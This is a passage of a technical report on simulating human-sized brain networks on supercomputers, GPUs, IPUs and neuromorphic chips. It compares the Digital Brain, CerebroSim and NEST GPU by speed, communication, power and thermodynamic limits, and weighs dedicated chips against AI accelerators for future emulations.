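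GPUs have a better balance of memory and speed for this job. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for about a billion synapses at 25 bytes each. At 3 spikes per second, these would produce about 2.9 billion events per second, less than the 3.5 billion GeNN delivered on the microcircuit. About 104,000 such workstations would draw 27 MW, close to the table's estimate, if communication didn't slow them down.

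AI companies already buy far more power than these simulations would need. The 750 MW in OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras is 28 times the GPU estimate and almost eight times the highest IPU estimate, though it may be spread over several sites. The GPU version would use over a million times as much power as the brain, but a single 100 MW data centre could run it with power left over for cooling and networking.

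## Scaling up to a whole human brain

Electricity is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a human-sized simulation. Coordinating thousands of computers is harder, because each one constantly needs data on which neurons on the others have fired. Two supercomputer simulations, the Digital Brain from Fudan University in Shanghai and CerebroSim (the LineShine simulation described earlier), have reached the human brain's 86 billion neurons. The developers of NEST GPU have tested a way of building networks that could hold as many synapses.

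### Many small messages and one slow processor

CerebroSim runs on LineShine as 294,912 processes, each of which holds part of the network. Feng and colleagues report that an average process sends spikes to about 19,000 others, though the number ranges from 224 to almost 92,000. If every process sent its spikes directly, the machine would carry 5.6 billion messages in a single round, most of them only a few hundred bytes long. The usual alternative is a standard routine that sends all spikes to all processes, but each process then has to search through many spikes it doesn't need.

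The load is also uneven. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) divides the brain into voxels, cubes of tissue 3 millimetres wide, and finds that some have 35 times as many outgoing connections as others. A single overloaded processor delays all the others. When the group enlarged a network from 20 to 1,000 GPUs, with 15 million neurons on each, the average GPU's computing time stayed about the same, but the slowest GPU's time rose.

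Realistic wiring makes both problems worse. A network with the same number of neurons and synapses ran much faster when the group connected each voxel to only two neighbours. Speed records set with simple wiring can therefore be misleading.

The index used to find the synapses for an incoming spike can also outgrow a process's memory. With one 8-byte entry for each of 86 billion neurons, the index would take 688 GB, while a LineShine process has only 36 GB. CerebroSim's index therefore lists only the neurons that have targets in the same process.

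### The Digital Brain

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) ran their network on 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and based the wiring on MRI scans of one of the authors. The scans determined how many neurons each of 23,863 voxels contains and how likely neurons in different voxels are to connect. The program then drew the individual connections at random. Neurons in the cortex have 1,000 inputs on average, while those in the cerebellum, which make up four-fifths of the total, have 100.

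These numbers imply 23.9 trillion connections, half the 47.8 trillion synapses that the group reports. This is probably because each connection has two weights, one for each of two receptor types, and the group counts each weight as a synapse.

Sources disagree about how the program represents these connections. Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe a data format that lists every connection with its sender, target and two weights. At 18 bytes per connection, the list would take 430 TB, almost twice the GPUs' combined 224 TB of memory. The full-size run must therefore have used a more compact format or kept some of the data elsewhere.

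To reduce traffic, the program places strongly connected voxels on the same GPU. This cut the traffic on the busiest route between GPUs by up to half, compared with filling the GPUs one after another. The program also limits how many partners each GPU has, with a method introduced in *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022). It works as follows:

1. The program divides the GPUs into groups that exchange a lot of data among themselves.
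2. GPUs in the same group send spikes to each other directly.
3. A spike for another group goes to a "bridge" GPU in the sender's own group, which passes it on to the target GPU.

Without groups, a GPU might need connections to all 14,011 others. With 118 groups of about 119 GPUs, it would need only about 240 connections, 118 to GPUs in its own group and 119 to GPUs in a group for which it serves as the bridge.

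### Why 65 times slower is hard to compare

The Digital Brain took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired about 7 times per second on average. It took 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The group measured these times over the last 0.8 seconds of a four-second simulation and excluded the time spent reading and writing files.

Quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the time, so most of the 65 seconds went on work that doesn't depend on spikes. Each GPU processed about 180 million synaptic events per second, a twentieth of GeNN's rate for the cortical microcircuit on a newer GPU. Part of the slowness arises within each GPU, since one GPU running alone simulated 10 million neurons with 100 inputs each about 18 times slower than real time. The average GPU in the full simulation held 6 million neurons, though with more connections, so uneven load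 and communication probably account for much of the rest.

The time step matters too. The Digital Brain uses 1 ms steps, while most of the simulations discussed so far use 0.1 ms. The table compares the Digital Brain with earlier runs surveyed in Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper. The last column gives the computing time per step.

| Year | Computer | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Times slower than real time | Time per step |
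|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1 ms | 388 | 388 ms |
| 2014 | K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 0.1 ms | 2,482 | 248 ms |
| 2019 | K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 0.1 ms | 322 | 32 ms |
| 2020 | K computer, cerebellum only | 68 billion | not given | 0.1 ms | 416 | 42 ms |
| 2023 | Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 65 | 65 ms |

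The 2019 run had about as many connections as the Digital Brain and finished each step in half the time. The Digital Brain did more work per second, because each of its steps covered ten times as much brain time and more neurons fired. But much of its advantage in the real-time factor comes from taking fewer steps.

Longer steps are also less accurate. In a test with 1,000 neurons, membrane voltages computed over one second with 1 ms steps differed by about 5 percent from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter. Lu and colleagues accept this error because they compare the model with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but they note that it tends to grow in longer runs. The model also has no synaptic delays, so its results provide little information about the timing of individual spikes.

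### How CerebroSim moves and delivers spikes

CerebroSim is the larger model, with 100 trillion synapses, and it includes synaptic delays, which the Digital Brain does not. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a general-purpose supercomputer with no GPUs. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports that the machine ranked first on the June 2026 TOP500 list with 2.198 exaflops.

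Spikes travel across a virtual grid, which has three dimensions in the fastest arrangement. Each process exchanges data directly with all the others in its row along each dimension. This extends the two-dimensional layout of the neuroAIx cluster. If the 294,912 processes formed a grid of 64 by 64 by 72, each would have 197 direct partners instead of 19,000, and any spike could arrive within three hops. At each hop, the program bundles spikes with the same next destination. The three-dimensional grids were 10 to 94 percent faster than the other layouts Feng's group tried.

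The program decides when to send a spike according to its delay:

1. It first sends all the spikes that must leave in the current step.
2. It then uses spare capacity to send spikes that are due later, while the processors go on computing.
3. If too many of these early packets are still in transit, it stops adding more, so that they don't hold up urgent spikes in the next step.
4. The receiving process keeps an early spike hidden from the simulation until the right step.

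As on the IPU, each thread handles its own target neurons, so spike delivery needs no atomic additions. Every thread has to read the full list of incoming spikes to find the synapses that lead to its neurons, but that takes little time compared with fetching the synapses. Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) had already divided networks by their incoming connections in *CORTEX*, on the Fugaku supercomputer, and Lyu later worked on CerebroSim.

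Delivery was fastest when both the synapses and their index were in the processors' high-bandwidth memory and the program requested the next synapse while working on the current one. Requesting data further ahead slowed delivery, because few synapses are active at a time and much of the extra data went unused.

### CerebroSim's missing speed

CerebroSim reached 24.44 petaflops with high scaling efficiency, but these results don't measure how fast the simulated brain ran. Feng's group reports that the weak-scaling tests took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds of computing, but doesn't give the biological time simulated or a real-time factor. Neither figure seems to have been published elsewhere.

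If the tests covered one second of biological time, CerebroSim ran about 2,900 times slower than real time. The tests would have had to cover about 45 seconds for its slowdown to match the Digital Brain's factor of 65.

The paper doesn't state the time step either, but it is probably 0.1 ms. The average delay of 76 steps would then be 7.6 ms, which is realistic, whereas steps of 1 ms would make it 76 ms. At six operations per neuron update, 24.44 petaflops would be enough to run the model almost five times faster than real time. But this estimate leaves out the program's other work, such as generating random background input, so the true speed could be far lower.

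It is also unclear whether the full-size run stored its synapses or regenerated them from a seed. The group tested regeneration on less than 1 percent of the brain's regions. The full network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which have 2.7 PB of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. That is enough to store every synapse and more than regeneration should require, so the full run may well have stored them. If it did, it is better evidence that such a machine could hold a measured brain, whose wiring cannot be regenerated from a seed.

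### Building a network without sending messages

Golosio and colleagues worked on an earlier stage, constructing the network. When a neuron on GPU A connects to a neuron on GPU B, B stores the synapse, but A needs a record of which neurons' spikes to send to B. In a random network, B picks the sending neurons at random and would then have to send A a list of them. With thousands of GPUs, exchanging these lists takes a long time.

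NEST GPU avoids them by giving each pair of GPUs a shared random seed. Suppose B needs senders from A:

1. Both GPUs start a random number generator from the same seed and draw the same senders, say neurons 40, 5 and 12.
2. Both sort them into the list 5, 12, 40. B also creates a local stand-in for each sender and attaches the synapses to it.
3. During the simulation, neuron 12 fires. A finds it in second place on the list and sends B the number 2.
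4. B looks up the second stand-in and delivers the spike through its synapses.

The group tested this on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo with a random network in which each neuron has 11,250 inputs. The largest run used 1,024 GPUs and had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so the group had four GPUs build their share of a bigger network as if thousands of others were present. These tests suggest that all 3,456 nodes of Leonardo's GPU section could hold a network with 35 trillion synapses and build it in about a minute and a half.

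Users can also keep the lists of senders in the host computers' memory, which slows construction and simulation but leaves more GPU memory for synapses. With the setting that uses the least GPU memory, peak GPU memory use stopped rising at about 3,072 nodes, or 12,288 GPUs. At that point there are more GPUs than inputs per neuron, and the number of distinct senders that each GPU has to list hardly grows.

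Golosio's group projects a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for JUPITER, Europe's exascale supercomputer in Jülich. They extrapolated this from memory use. JUPITER has almost twice as many nodes as Leonardo's GPU section, so each JUPITER node would have to hold at least 14 billion synapses, compared with 10 billion in the tests. The projection doesn't include how fast the network would run.

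The test network is easier to simulate than a brain because every GPU has the same amount of work, but harder because any neuron can connect to any other, whereas most connections in a brain are local. Golosio and colleagues suggest sending messages directly between GPUs that hold neighbouring tissue and using group-wide exchanges for long-range connections. Users currently have to balance the load themselves. The shared seed works only for wiring that the program generates, not for a measured connectome.

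### How much of a particular brain these models contain

The Digital Brain comes closest to modelling an individual, but most of its wiring is random. About 0.7 percent of its voxel pairs are connected, which gives roughly 4 million measured connection strengths for 24 trillion connections, or one measurement for every 6 million connections. The scans also can't show which way a connection runs. Within a voxel, which in the cortex holds over 800,000 neurons, the wiring follows a general scheme based on data from cats.

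Lu and colleagues compared the model's activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. This correlation reflects fitting more than prediction, because the method keeps adjusting the model's synaptic strengths to follow the measured signals. The group also fitted a version with 200 million neurons and used the results to set up the full-size model.

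Lu, Zeng and colleagues later ran a better test in *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (2024). They fitted only the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and let its activity drive a model of 20 billion neurons. The average correlation across the brain was 0.62. It fell when they replaced long-range connections with local ones, so the coarse wiring from the scans carries useful information.

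The correlation also rose with the number of neurons, which the group takes as evidence that scale matters. Averaging over more neurons could explain part of this effect. The smallest model had only about 3,000 neurons per voxel, and the random firing of so few neurons makes the simulated signal noisier.

Researchers have also run a limited test of the Digital Brain's behaviour. The man whose brain it models rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures, and ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his own. But the model's input came from signals measured in his visual cortex during the same task, rather than from the pictures themselves, so the input already contained information about his response.

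CerebroSim has had no comparable test. Feng's group shows the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. The epileptic version fires more irregularly, but the group doesn't compare either version with recordings from people. The group also acknowledges a mismatch between such simulations and functional MRI, and it left out plasticity because too little is known to set the learning rules for a whole brain. NEST GPU's test network doesn't represent any brain.

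Zanichelli and colleagues want future emulations to pass stricter tests, including tests of how they behave in a body and respond to controlled interventions. The necessary data don't exist for humans. No method has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain.

### The largest neuromorphic runs are far smaller

CerebroSim has over 300,000 times as many synapses as the cortical microcircuit that ran on SpiNNaker, and almost 7 million times as many as the fruit fly model on Loihi 2. Those two are among the best-documented brain models on neuromorphic machines. Both ran in real time, except that the fly model ran faster when its activity was low. The Digital Brain ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Even by their stated capacities, Darwin Monkey and Hala Point could each hold only about a thousandth as many synapses as CerebroSim.

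A human-sized network designed for neuromorphic chips has run only on a supercomputer. In the Blue Gene/Q run in the table, IBM simulated 256 million TrueNorth cores. Building that network in hardware would have taken 62,500 chips. At 65 milliwatts each, the chips would have drawn only about 4 kilowatts in total, but each neuron would have had at most 256 inputs.

Memory explains most of the difference in size. One LineShine node has 576 GB, over twenty times the combined memory of Hala Point's neuron cores. Twelve or thirteen of these nodes match the external memory of the million-core SpiNNaker machine, and CerebroSim used 18,432 nodes.

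## How much faster than real time a brain could run

The human-sized Digital Brain ran at least 65 times slower than real time, while four IPUs simulated a small piece of cortex almost 23 times faster than real time. Engineering problems, such as slow networks and chips that waste energy, limit speed long before the laws of physics do. The physical limits are that no signal can travel faster than light and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

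### One microsecond per exchange

If a model has a minimum delay of 0.1 ms and runs 100 times faster than real time, its processors have 1 microsecond (µs) for each exchange of spikes. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 µs for a single hop on LineShine's network. Senk and colleagues give 5 µs per message for an older version of InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network, and 0.5 µs for a modern one, which is still half the available time.

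Adding processors doesn't solve this, because it divides the computing but not the communication delay:

time per step = computing time on one processor ÷ number of processors + communication delay

Suppose 1,000 processors need 10 µs to compute a step of 0.1 ms, and communication takes 1 µs:

| Processors | Computing | Communication | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 µs | 1 µs | 9 times |
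| 10,000 | 1 µs | 1 µs | 50 times |
| 100,000 | 0.1 µs | 1 µs | 91 times |
| Unlimited | 0 µs | 1 µs | 100 times |

A real machine would be slower, since messages need more hops in a larger network. With three hops at LineShine's latency, the maximum falls to 31 times real time. GPUs that launch several kernels per step are limited to about ten times real time.

A longer minimum delay relaxes the limit. If every delay were at least 1.5 ms, the processors would have 15 µs per exchange at 100 times real time. Modellers could lengthen the shortest delays to gain speed, but this would change the timing of the network's activity.

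A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a human brain emulation could run at up to about five times real time. It assumes 20,000 H100 GPUs, enough to store the synapses, with 4.3 million five-compartment neurons on each. Computing one time step would take 11 µs, which is within the 20 µs available at five times real time but over the 10 µs available at ten times. The limit comes from cost, since more GPUs would shorten the computing time.

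The estimate is probably too optimistic for that number of GPUs, because the 11 µs covers only arithmetic. If each compartment reads or writes ten 2-byte numbers per step, each GPU has to move 430 MB per step, which takes 143 µs at the post's figure of 3 TB per second. The emulation would then run slower than real time. Reaching five times real time would take at least seven times as many GPUs.

### Why a large machine can still be fast

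Distance also limits speed, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 metres in 1 µs. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that a signal takes about 1 ms to cross the brain along axons that carry it at 100 metres per second. Light travels 300 km in that time, so the parts of a real-time emulation could be that far apart. In fibre the distance is 200 km, and doubling the emulation's speed halves that distance.

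The table gives the time available for three biological delays and the length of fibre that light covers in that time:

| Speed relative to real time | 0.1 ms delay | 1 ms delay | 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 µs, 200 m | 10 µs, 2 km | 100 µs, 20 km |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 µs, 20 m | 1 µs, 200 m | 10 µs, 2 km |
| 10,000 times | 0.01 µs, 2 m | 0.1 µs, 20 m | 1 µs, 200 m |

These are upper limits, because switches and processors use up part of the time.

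Long delays help because they occur mostly between distant neurons. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, according to *Scales*, a chapter of the economist Robin Hanson's book about emulations. At the slowest speed, a signal travels only 0.05 mm in 0.1 ms. If the machine keeps neighbouring neurons on the same chip, most of the spikes with short delays don't have to cross the network. The cortical microcircuit can't be used to demonstrate this advantage because its delays don't depend on distance.

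Chips that hold distant regions could then exchange spikes less often than cores within a chip do. CerebroSim already uses long delays to send many of its spikes early. Borders between chips are difficult because they separate close neighbours. Gap junctions are also a problem because they have no delay, so the neurons they connect would have to share a chip.

At 100 times real time, neighbouring neurons have 1 µs to exchange spikes, and on-chip connections are fast enough for this. The fastest signals between distant regions have 10 µs, enough for nine hops on LineShine's network. Present technology can therefore handle communication across a large machine, but the chips would have to compute much faster. The IPUs take 4.4 µs per step of the microcircuit and would have only 1 µs.

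**At 1,000 times real time,** one hop on LineShine takes longer than the 1 µs available for the fastest signals across the brain. The machine would need a faster network and have to fit within about 200 metres. The links that Heinemann and Schemmel propose for BrainScaleS-2 would be fast enough, since a spike took 16 ns per hop in their simulation. Each step would have to finish within 0.1 µs, which is about 180 clock cycles on an IPU. An IPU currently needs about 8,000 cycles per step.

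**At 10,000 times real time,** a step lasts 10 nanoseconds, or 18 IPU clock cycles. Only analog circuits such as BrainScaleS-1 have run brain models this fast. A spike takes at least 120 nanoseconds to cross a BrainScaleS-1 wafer and take effect, but the fastest signals across a whole brain would have only 100 nanoseconds. A machine simulating a human-sized brain at this speed would have to be less than 20 metres wide and use a new kind of network.

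### Power and heat

At a fixed energy per synaptic event, power rises in proportion to speed. The table starts from the estimated 1.3 megawatts (MW) needed to run a human-sized network of point neurons in real time, assuming the IPUs' 13 nanojoules per event and one spike per second per neuron. The last column gives the flow of water needed to remove the heat in the second column if the water warms by 10 °C.

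| Speed relative to real time | 1 spike per second | 3 spikes per second | Cooling water per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 MW | 3.9 MW | 31 kg |
| 100 | 130 MW | 390 MW | 3.1 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 1.3 GW | 3.9 GW | 31 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 13 GW | 39 GW | 310 tonnes |

The 750 MW in OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras would be enough to run a brain at 100 times real time under either estimate. Under the lower estimate, running one at 1,000 times real time would take about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

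Speed doesn't change the energy needed to simulate a given stretch of biological time. By the lower estimate, a simulated year takes 11.4 gigawatt-hours whether the machine runs for a year at 1.3 MW or for 3.7 days at 130 MW. The main difference is that the faster machine needs a larger power supply and cooling system.

The proportional rule is only approximate. Slowing a machine down saves less power than the rule predicts, because idle chips still use some.

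Faster chips often need a higher voltage, and the energy of each switching event rises with the square of the voltage. A SpiNNaker2 core needs 0.8 volts instead of 0.5 to double its clock speed, so each switching event takes about 2.6 times as much energy. Better designs can offset this increase. Senk's group projects about 10 nanojoules per event for a dedicated machine that runs the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time.

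Heat also makes it harder to build a compact machine. At 10,000 times real time, a 13 GW machine in a cube 20 metres wide would produce 1.6 MW of heat per cubic metre, about 100 times as much as the brain does. At 1,000 times, the cube could be 200 metres wide and would produce 160 watts per cubic metre. A tenfold increase in speed raises the heat per cubic metre 10,000-fold, because the power grows tenfold while the volume shrinks a thousandfold.

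### The thermodynamic minimum

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives the energy of one switching event in a modern computer as about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 3,500 times the limit. One synaptic event on the IPUs uses 4.5 trillion times the limit, because it involves many switching events and the chips also use energy for other work.

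A fairer comparison counts all the bits that a simulation erases. *Scenarios and branch points* estimates that an arithmetic operation on N-bit numbers erases at least about N bits. A human-sized network of point neurons needs about 5.3 quadrillion operations per simulated second. With 32-bit numbers, the minimum power in real time is then:

5.3 quadrillion × 32 bits × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 0.5 milliwatts

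The thermodynamic minimum power for simulating a brain a million times faster than real time would be only about 500 watts. Present chips need over two billion times the minimum, so thermodynamics leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

More detailed models have a higher minimum power. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) considered a model with a separate compartment for each of 800 trillion synapses. Each compartment needs 1.2 million operations per simulated second. If each operation erased 32 bits, running the model in real time would take at least about 90 watts, more than four times the brain's power consumption.

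How close the brain itself comes to the limit depends almost entirely on how many bits it erases. The table compares three assumptions at body temperature:

| Assumption | Bits erased per second | Minimum power | Brain's 20 watts relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per spike | 10¹¹ | 0.3 nanowatts | 67 billion times |
| 1 bit per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ | 0.3 microwatts | 67 million times |
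| 128 bits per digital operation | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 watts | 8 times |

Sandberg took the first assumption from Monteforte and Wolf, who calculated how fast a simulated network loses information about its earlier state. He calls the resulting bound very weak. He used too low a value for Landauer's limit at body temperature, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules instead of 3.0 × 10⁻²¹, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of bits.

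The last row comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which attributes about 3 of the brain's watts to computing and communication and concludes that they use only 1.26 times the minimum. But the calculation assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and erases two 64-bit numbers in each. There is no reason to think that neurons store numbers this way, as computers do, so the result is weak evidence that the brain is near the minimum.

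Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing information. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records the objection that a computer must erase its old input before loading a new one, which cancels the energy savings. A brain model could run for a long time on little input, but it also loses information internally. For instance, a point neuron's voltage resets to the same value after a spike, whatever it was before, so a reversible machine would have to keep storing the old values. Sandberg adds that error correction uses energy unless the machine is extremely slow and cold. Reversible computing therefore suits a fast emulation poorly.

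### Published claims about emulation speed

Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time, because researchers usually choose a model small enough to finish in a reasonable time on the computers they have. This reasoning is weak for a human brain, because its size is fixed. They also wrote that early emulations would probably run slower than biology if computing power was the bottleneck. The second prediction better fits the record so far.

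Their estimates also show how much speed depends on detail. They estimate that a human-sized spiking network needs 10¹⁸ operations per second to run in real time, and that a model with compartments and ion channels needs 10²². LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in the standard supercomputer benchmark. If arithmetic were the only limit, it could run the spiking network about twice as fast as real time, but the detailed model would run about 4,500 times slower than real time.

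Sandberg's 2016 paper responds to a power estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss and makes no claim about how fast an emulation could run. Krauss had estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts. Sandberg objects that such a calculation can give almost any answer, depending on how many operations one assumes. Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. His 10 terawatts is also nearly eight million times the 1.3 MW estimate for point neurons.

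Hanson makes the boldest claims. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations ("ems"), he argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. One of the two reasons *Scales* gives is that electronic signals travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. The lower figure applies because the machine has to match the fastest fibres. That figure also assumes a machine no larger than a brain. If the machine were 150 metres wide, about 1,000 times the width of a brain, the maximum would be around 1,250 times human speed.

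Hanson's second reason is that a neuron takes at least 20 ms to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 such cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain. The IPUs run the microcircuit at only 22.7 times real-time speed, because they take about 1.6 million cycles to simulate 20 ms of it, 160 times Hanson's figure, and each cycle lasts about 370 times as long as his.

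Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough. At the IPUs' energy per event, a human-sized network running a million times faster than real time would draw 1.3 terawatts. Reducing that to 1.3 gigawatts would require 13 picojoules per event, still 65 times what the brain uses at the same firing rate. Hanson's speed is thus physically conceivable, but would require a machine much smaller and more efficient than any now in use.

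At low speeds, cost also stops falling in proportion to speed, because a slow emulation still needs memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest affordable emulations would run between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. On chips that store the synapses beside the cores, memory dominates the cost at much higher speeds. Holding a human brain's synapses would take 1.3 million IPUs, which could run the network up to about 24 times faster than real time at 3 spikes per second if communication kept up. A slower emulation would need just as many IPUs.

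In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses speeds of 10,000 and a million times human speed to illustrate what a fast emulation could do, such as writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He doesn't derive these speeds from a machine design. Hanson's blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* quotes an argument that a million emulated AI researchers could each work at a million times human speed. At the IPUs' energy per event, those researchers would together need about seven times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

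### When extra speed is useful

An emulation that controls a robot or talks with people gains little from running faster than real time. At 1,000 times human speed, waiting one second for a reply would feel like 17 minutes. Senk and colleagues argue for faster simulation, but not for systems that interact with the real world. *The Age of Em* suggests giving faster emulations smaller bodies, which move more quickly. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have a body a millimetre tall. The smaller body would be easier to control, but people would still seem just as slow.

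A virtual body and environment can run at the emulation's speed, but they need computing power too. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment needs several hundred trillion operations per second in real time. At 1,000 times real time, it would need several hundred quadrillion, a sizeable share of LineShine's capacity. Realistic touch might need thousands of updates per second in real time, and therefore millions at 1,000 times that speed.

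The environment would also have to keep up without long interruptions. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people develop mental deficits after a few days without sensory input or movement. A brain running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three days in just over four minutes of real time.

Speed matters most for learning and development. With plasticity included, simulating 20 years of a brain's life would take:

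- 10.6 months at the IPUs' 22.7 times real time
- 73 days at 100 times
- 7.3 days at 1,000 times
- 17.5 hours at 10,000 times

No machine has simulated learning in a human-sized network at any of these speeds, and plasticity would add to the work in each step.

Running many copies in real time is often easier than running one copy faster. A hundred copies use about as much power as one copy at 100 times real time, and they don't need a faster network. They suit experiments that can run in parallel, such as testing different parameters. But each copy would still take 20 years to simulate 20 years, and Senk's group points out that researchers often need the result of one simulation before they can plan the next. A hundred copies would also need a hundred times the memory of one, or 70 PB in total at 7 bytes per synapse.

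## Choosing between dedicated chips and AI accelerators

Teams planning a large simulation usually have to buy hardware before they know how detailed the model must be. Chips designed for spiking networks can save energy and time, but a change in the model can make them useless. GPUs deliver spikes inefficiently, but they run almost any model and are easy to replace. The table compares the main options on factors other than speed.

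| | Who supports it | Changing the neuron model | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Nvidia and others | New code, compiled in seconds to minutes | Regular new generations |
| IPU | Graphcore, owned by SoftBank | Recompiling in seconds | Uncertain |
| SpiNNaker2 | Sparxity and TU Dresden | New C program | Maker is turning to AI |
| Loihi 2 | Intel | Small program in fixed-point arithmetic | Successor unconfirmed |
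| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg University | Only within the circuits' range | Research project |

### Cost and delivery time

A team that rents GPUs can start within days, whereas dedicated machines have often arrived late, and their software even later. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden still lacks its full-scale software, and BrainScaleS-2 has not yet been built at the scale of a full wafer.

Energy savings hardly matter for a single lab, because a GPU workstation that runs the cortical microcircuit around the clock uses about $230 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A human-sized network of point neurons, running in real time on about 104,000 such workstations, would use $118 million of electricity in five years. The GPUs alone would cost another $166 million at the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599.

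A dedicated chip that needed a tenth of the energy would save $106 million over those five years. If it cost as much to manufacture as the GPUs, that saving would have to cover the chip's design and software. The saving is slightly more than the $90 million that Sparxity has raised, but less than a fifth of the $600 million that Graphcore raised in equity. The energy saving alone is therefore a weak business case unless the chip also sells to other customers.

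### The case for dedicated hardware

Oliver Rhodes, whose group ran the microcircuit in real time on SpiNNaker, bases the case for dedicated chips on data movement. He told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that keeping data near a chip's cores saves the energy of moving it, and that the processors can sleep while no spikes arrive. He acknowledges that this design restricts which algorithms the chip can run.

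Senk's group adds that specialized machines have run faster than expected given their old process nodes, so modern transistors should speed them up further. The group includes Rhodes, SpiNNaker's designer Steve Furber and NEST developer Markus Diesmann.

The main argument for analog hardware is that it is fast and doesn't slow down as the network grows. The drawback is that it distorts the model, though users can partly correct this with the method from Petrovici's group.

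Aimone overstates the difficulty in calling connectome-scale simulation "intractable on conventional hardware". Wang and Aimone (2024) had already written in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that supercomputers were close to simulating the human brain at scale. CerebroSim has since reached the brain's full number of neurons, though speed is still a problem at that size.

The data-movement argument is a sound reason to put memory close to the cores, but neuromorphic chips are not the only ones that do this. Graphcore's IPU stores every synapse in on-chip memory, while the first SpiNNaker stores them in external memory.

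### The case for AI accelerators

AI sales fund GPU development on a scale that brain research can't match. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its data-centre business takes in as much revenue in two hours as Sparxity has raised since 2021.

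Brain modellers benefit from advances in AI accelerators without paying for chip design. GeNN ran the microcircuit almost seven times faster on a 2023 GPU than on a 2018 one, partly because the software had also improved. But spiking simulations gain more from investment in memory and networks than from investment in matrix units.

Software for general-purpose machines also lasts longer than any chip. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* (2026) reports that NEST, after three decades of development, is now one of 52 programs in a standard industry test of processors. This gives processor makers a commercial reason to run it well. Even a dedicated machine, the SpiNNaker2 system at Jülich, depends on NEST as its reference.

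Programs for ordinary supercomputers are fairly easy to move as well. Feng and colleagues wrote CerebroSim's communication code for LineShine's network, but they also made a version that uses MPI, the standard message-passing library, and it was only 19 to 35 percent slower in their tests. Moving a model to SpiNNaker or Loihi 2 has taken far more work, including developing new ways to divide the simulated network among the cores.

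### Will Graphcore's IPU last?

The IPU holds the speed record for the microcircuit, but its maker, Graphcore, has struggled. Graphcore shipped its first chip to Microsoft in 2018, and investors valued the company at $2.77 billion at the end of 2020. It then failed to find the investment it needed, and SoftBank bought it in 2024 (Coulter, *Japan’s SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*). 7wData, a secondary source, puts Graphcore's 2022 revenue at only $2.7 million and its losses at $204.6 million, and attributes the failure of a partnership with Microsoft's cloud service to software problems.

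SoftBank is still investing in Graphcore, including a reported $457 million in May 2026, but the future of the IPU is less certain. Jon Peddie Research's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank* describes a successor called Izanagi, which combines the IPU's parallel processing with server processors from Ampere, another SoftBank company. SoftBank planned to install Izanagi in large AI data centres in 2026, and it was unclear whether Graphcore would sell it under its own name. Poplar, the IPU's programming software, is merging with Ampere's software.

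If Izanagi changes the IPU's memory layout, the microcircuit simulator may need a redesign and could run more slowly. A team that already has IPUs can use them, but a new buyer should first get a commitment to several years of software support.

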